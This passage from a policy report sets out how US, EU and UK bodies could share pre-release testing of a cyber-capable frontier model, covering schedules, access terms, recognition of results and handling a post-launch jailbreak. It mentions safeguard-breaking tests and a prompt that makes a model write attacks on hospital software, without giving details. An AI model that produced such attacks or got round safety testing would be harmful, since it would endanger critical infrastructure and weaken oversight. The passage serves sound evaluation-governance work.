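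The overall acceptance rate would reveal less about reliability than a comparison of easy and difficult cases, such as minor updates and major launches, or quiet months and weeks when a rival was about to release something. A developer that granted 19 out of 20 requests might have refused access to the only model with a serious flaw. If developers shortened access whenever a test was likely to hurt them, voluntary access would be unreliable when it matters most. If most refusals were made at a government's request, a duty on developers to grant access would be aimed at the wrong party.

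Developers could act before a register exists. Before a test begins, a company could publicly commit to postponing its launch by, say, two weeks if the testers demonstrated a particular failure, and let the testers announce whether they had done so. If several developers kept such a promise while competing closely, that would be the best evidence yet that consent is enough. Legislators would have a much stronger case for a legal duty if a developer broke the promise or refused to make it.

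## How the tasks could be divided for one model release

Suppose an American company has trained a closed model that can find flaws in software and write working attacks on them. The company wants to sell the model in the United States, the European Union and Britain. It takes part in the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409, has signed the EU's Code of Practice and is willing to let Britain's AISI test the model. Most of the arrangements that would apply to this imaginary company and its model are real.

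### Who would hold each task

The table shows who would be responsible for each of the six tasks if one view prevailed completely. CAISSI is the new name for CAISI, the US testing centre.

| Task | Developers | Security agencies | State institutes | Regulator | Independent evaluators | Countries together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting access standards | Company | US agencies, with the company | Company, after talks with the institute | Regulator, in published rules | Evaluators propose; company or regulator accepts | Network drafts; each country adopts |
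| Granting access | Company | Company, aware of export controls | Company | Company, under a legal duty | Company, unless a law requires it | Company; its government may object |
| Testing | Company and invited outsiders | NSA and CAISSI | AISI or CAISSI | Regulator or its appointed experts | Evaluators, alongside the company | Institutes, divided by skill |
| Release and early users | Company | Company decides on release; both choose early users | Company | Company, unless the regulator intervenes | Company | Company and national authorities |
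| Checking decisions | Company's own governance | No independent body | Institute, by comparing its results with the system card | Regulator, then courts | Evaluators | Several institutes |
| Withdrawing access | Company | Company or Commerce Department | Company, or ministers with a legal power | Company or regulator | Company or a government | Company or a government |

The company grants access in every column because it holds the model, but the views differ on whether it may refuse. Testing is the easiest task to share, since several teams can examine the same model at once. The NSA could compare the model's attacks with those of foreign spies while AISI tries to break the safeguards.

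State institutes and independent evaluators complement each other because an institute can use classified information and an evaluator can publish without a minister's permission. A regulator can also work with independent evaluators; for example, the AI Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts. A company can choose its own early customers while a regulator has the right to examine the model, because these are separate tasks.

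The views conflict when two bodies both want to make the final decision, for example if the company wants to give a bank early access and the US agencies object. The security view is compatible with international testing if the agencies only want to take part, but not if they insist that everyone else wait, as the White House did in September 2026.

### The testing calendar

The order allows up to 30 days for the US review. The EU's code suggests at least 20 business days for most outside evaluations, which is 28 calendar days if there are no public holidays. No rule sets how long a second government's review would take, so the 14 days for Britain below are an assumption.

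| Schedule | US review | Outside evaluation | British tests | Testing ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | Days 1–30 | Days 31–58 | Days 59–72 | Day 72 |
| US agencies start a week early | Days 1–30 | Days 8–35 | Days 8–21 | Day 35 |
| All at once | Days 1–30 | Days 1–28 | Days 1–14 | Day 30 |

Testing in parallel saves 42 days. Anthropic happened to choose a delay of the same length on 30 November 2026, when it postponed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). A leading developer will therefore wait this long if it thinks its protections are inadequate, but the same delay is much harder to justify if the testers are only waiting for each other.

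The middle schedule could be a compromise with the White House. American agencies would get a week to start repairing their own networks before anyone else saw the model, and testing would end only five days later than if everyone started together.

None of the schedules includes time for repairs. If a tester finds a serious flaw on the last day, and the company needs ten days to fix it and five more for a retest, the parallel schedule ends on day 45 and the sequential one on day 87. The advantage of testing in sequence is that a flaw found early can be fixed before the next team starts, but the earlier teams will then have tested a version that won't be released.

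According to the law firm BCLP, signatories of the code must give the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. The Commission does not have to approve the launch. The company could write most of the report during the tests but would need a little time at the end to add the last results.

It is unclear whether the US framework allows parallel testing. The order gives the government access before "other trusted partners", and officials might count AISI or an independent evaluator as one of those partners. According to Conner, the framework's secrecy also leaves open whether it bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A company planning a launch would have to ask officials privately.

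Parallel testing would also require the teams to share several things:

- the same version of the model, with the same tools, and prompt notice of any change;
- an outline of who is testing what, so that they repeat only the most important tests;
- urgent findings, with enough detail for another team to reproduce them.

The NSA could keep its classified test questions secret and still warn AISI that the model can attack a certain kind of system. Without that warning, AISI might finish testing on day 14 unaware of a danger that American testers had found on day 10.

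The company would need enough staff and computing power to support three teams at once. If it lacked them, staggering the start dates would be better than giving each team too little help. A team with only 14 days would also have to choose its tests carefully. According to a summary by the AI Security Institute, France's institute recommends first working out which results would affect a decision.

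### Common access levels, contracts and premises

**Common access levels** would save the company from negotiating the depth of access three times. AL2 would suit this model if its cyber skills were a large advance. The agreement should list the permissions and set how long testers can keep using the version they tested. Charnock and colleagues note that other researchers can repeat a test only if that version remains available after the company replaces it.

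A **standard testing agreement** would settle most of the legal terms in advance. *Frontier AI Auditing* explains that developers now usually give outsiders access to private information under individually negotiated contracts, and that the public rarely sees the terms. The US order already names some subjects for a standard agreement. Its requirements, quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.

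Those requirements mainly protect the developer. Testers would also need a guaranteed period of access, a right to publish and a named contact at the company who can solve problems quickly. After the July 2026 incident at AISI, the agreement should also specify who monitors the tests and who compensates outsiders if the model harms them. Some of the terms on independence and publication could come from AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard.

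If the teams shared one secure facility, the company could avoid checking the security of three sites. The teams would connect to one protected copy of the model and run their attacks on one isolated network. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a similar arrangement for the most sensitive documents, which only some members of an audit team would read, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

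But one mistake in a shared network could also affect every team. Leaving it connected to the internet would make all the tests dangerous, and configuring a target incorrectly could make all the results wrong. So at least one team should repeat the most important tests on a network it built itself. The NSA would need separate rooms for its classified work. A facility in the United States would need the government's assurance that British and European testers could use the model there, because the June export-control letter barred foreign nationals even inside the country.

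### Recognition of another body's results

If Britain trusted an American test, AISI could spend its two weeks on something else. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends that institutes start by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, then gradually explore mutual recognition of results. This order makes sense because institutes have scored the same model differently even without making mistakes.

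The most detailed basis for recognition is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It recommends using the same scoring rules and graders whenever models are compared. Prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to get the best performance from each model, since a prompt that suits one may not suit another. Evaluators should also compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample.

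The guidance is much less help with this model because it leaves out the most important parts of assessing a model that can attack computer networks. It does not cover AI agents that carry out long tasks, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps its users, or the interpretation of results. Governments could soon recognise each other's scores on simple question-and-answer tests, but they would still have to repeat the simulated attacks.

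They can also write tests with private firms. In October, for example, Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark, DualChem, through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A similar benchmark for cyberattacks could give several institutes a common starting point.

Differences in law between jurisdictions are another obstacle. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that some jurisdictions emphasise what a model can do, while others emphasise access controls or human oversight. It recommends building safety arguments from parts that a company can adapt to each jurisdiction's rules. The company could then give Britain and the EU the same test results and explain separately how those results meet each one's requirements.

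A government can accept another country's test results while judging the risk for itself. If CAISI finds that the model completes 12 of 20 attacks on a simulated network, Britain could accept that figure and still decide that the risk to its hospitals is too high. This limited recognition is more realistic than asking one government to approve a model on behalf of another. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies would prefer more uniform testing across institutes, so they would probably support it.

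### Publication, disagreements and notice

The **publication rules** should be settled before anyone knows the results. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators publish enough for readers to judge a test's quality and, where feasible, for other evaluators to repeat it. For this model, testers could publish their main conclusions and state which version they examined, what access they had and how much time they had. They would withhold working attacks and successful jailbreaks until the company had fixed the problem, or for longer if criminals could use them against other models.

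*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving full reports to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. It would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. This example assumes a limit of five business days for corrections, which would stop the company from delaying an unwelcome report until after the launch.

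The parties also need a **route for disagreements**. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* calls for channels to resolve disputes across borders, but these are only useful if the parties have agreed who will repeat a disputed test and who will decide if the repeat does not settle it. Another technical team can review disputed evidence, but a court is needed to settle a dispute over whether a government may block the model. Access to a court is one of the protections that the Center for American Progress wants Congress to provide.

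**Notice of withdrawal** was very short in June 2026, when the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes (HSF Kramer, 2026). A real emergency may justify such short notice. In other cases, the company should tell customers when they will lose access, why, and whether an older model can do their work in the meantime.

Testers should normally keep their access when customers lose theirs, because somebody has to check whether the fix works. Any future export-control letter should therefore exempt approved foreign testers.

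### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

In the US review, the NSA both helps set the threshold and applies it, a problem the shared processes above would not solve. In October, the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, argued in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch errors. The federation proposed two changes.

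The Defense Department would designate federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) as independent assessors. Universities and nonprofits run these centres under long-term government agreements. The federation names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already work with the agencies involved and have experience in AI and cybersecurity. The centres would assess the evidence, but federal officials with security clearance would make the final decision.

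NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be based on function, presumably what an organisation does, such as running a power grid. An electricity company could then see whether it qualified, and the government could still keep the names of approved partners secret. For a model sold in three markets, NIST would also have to specify whether a British or European electricity company could apply.

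The federation compares its plan with FedRAMP, the US programme that vets cloud services for government use. In FedRAMP's traditional process, an accredited assessor examines the service and an official decides whether an agency may use it. The comparison supports separating testing from approval, since this has worked for many ordinary cloud products. But cloud companies usually choose and pay their FedRAMP assessors, the same arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. The federation's plan is better than FedRAMP in this respect because FFRDCs would not depend on developers' money.

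**Cost** is a modest objection. The federation argues that the expense is manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. But each assessment would need specialists and computing power, and the government would have to pay for more of both or take them from other defence work. It could probably afford this for a few frontier models a year, but less easily if the centres had to assess every update.

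FedRAMP's record on delay is mixed. By the programme's own account, cited in Will (2026), *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, its faster "20x" process took over 17 months from announcement to first entry-level certification. Nearly 100 products had begun the process by November. The 17 months include designing and testing the new system, so they do not measure how long one assessment takes, but they suggest that a new layer of AI review might not be ready for the next few generations of models.

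A slow FedRAMP decision also does less damage than a slow AI review, because a cloud company can sell to private customers while it waits, but a delay in the AI review could keep a model from everybody. The FFRDC should therefore start on the first day and work alongside the NSA, which would add nothing to the 30-day calendar. If it started afterwards and took an assumed 14 days, testing would end on day 44 in the parallel schedule and day 86 in the sequential one.

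The plan's main weakness is the assessor's **limited independence from its sponsoring agency**. FFRDCs have little reason to please an AI company, but they have reason to please the department that funds them, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. The NSA sponsors one of the four candidates, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, which may know the subject extremely well but would be a poor choice to check the NSA's decisions. A developer in a legal dispute with the Defense Department, as Anthropic was in 2026, would also have good reason to object to an assessor the department chose.

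Congress could reduce this problem by having another agency choose the assessor and by requiring the NSA to give a congressional committee written reasons when it rejects the assessor's findings. It could also add laboratories with a different sponsor. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Christopher Covino recommends the Energy Department's national laboratories for work on critical infrastructure because they have the expertise and facilities to test industrial systems. With these changes, the plan would give the American review a useful second opinion, but Britain and the EU would still not get one because they could not see the classified evidence.

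### If the testers disagree about a danger

In an invented example, AISI gets the model to take over a simulated company network in 4 of 20 attempts, while CAISSI fails in all 20 of its own. If the true success rate were 20% in both laboratories, CAISSI would have only a 1.2% chance of no successes (0.8²⁰). Bad luck is therefore unlikely, and the teams probably used different prompts, tools or networks. If AISI had succeeded only once, the results could easily be compatible, because a true rate of 5% would give CAISSI a 36% chance of no successes.

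The views in the table differ on who decides. On the developers' view, the company chooses which result to believe, although it would profit from believing CAISI. On the security view, the NSA director decides, using a threshold that AISI cannot see. State institutes can only advise the company and their governments. An independent evaluator can repeat the test and publish the findings, and the international network can organise a comparison. The Commission can demand documents or appoint experts, but it would struggle to finish a formal evaluation before the planned launch.

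A better procedure would start with each institute giving the other its prompts, settings and records of the attempts, except for classified material. CAISSI and an independent evaluator would then each run AISI's version of the test. If either reproduced AISI's result, the company should treat the ability as real, even if another team had failed to find it. If neither did, AISI would have to check whether its network was unrealistically easy or its grader had counted failures as successes.

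Meanwhile, the company could give the model to vetted defenders but delay the public release for up to ten business days. The ten-day limit is an assumption. The delay would let a cautious tester briefly block the release, which might make some developers less frank with testers. But without it, the company could release the model before the repeat test was finished, and the result would come too late to affect that decision.

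The repeat would not settle a disagreement about how much a known ability matters. The dispute over Fable 5 was partly such a disagreement, since Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) attributes the controls to a disagreement about whether the model was safe to deploy. Even with a common scale for rating jailbreaks, someone would have to decide how much risk is acceptable and explain the decision.

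### If a serious flaw appears after release

Suppose all the testers clear the model, but two weeks after launch a researcher finds a prompt that makes the public version write attacks on hospital software. No criminal is known to have used the prompt yet.

The company can act fastest, and under every view it would act if it agreed that the flaw was serious. It could first block requests about cyberattacks or send them to an older model, as Fable 5 already did with some high-risk requests. Most customers would still have a working product. If that failed, the company could turn the whole model off. But hospitals may be using the model to find and repair flaws, so turning it off could leave them less protected.

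If the company refused to act, the options in the table would differ greatly between the US, the EU and the UK. The US Commerce Department could try another export-control letter, which might cut off European and British customers without any consultation with their governments. The Commission could ask the company to restrict or recall the model in the EU, and could try interim measures if the danger was urgent. In the UK, AISI could confirm the flaw and warn ministers, but it could not withdraw the model. Independent evaluators could alert the governments privately and publish a warning once doing so would no longer help attackers.

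European rules might not require the flaw to be reported in time. BCLP explains that developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure caused by their model, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines apply after harm has occurred, so a dangerous prompt that nobody has yet misused may not trigger them. The standard testing agreement could therefore require the company to tell every test team within 24 hours of confirming a serious jailbreak. This deadline is also an assumption, but the testers would already have secure accounts and could quickly check whether the same prompt worked on other models.

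A government that still had to force a withdrawal could limit its order to the dangerous function and have another body review the order within, say, seven days. The company and the test teams would keep access to work on the repair. Before customers got the full model back, at least one outside team should repeat the attack on the new version. It should also check how often the new version refuses harmless requests, because Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 increased such refusals. Customers would need to know about any increase before they relied on the model again.
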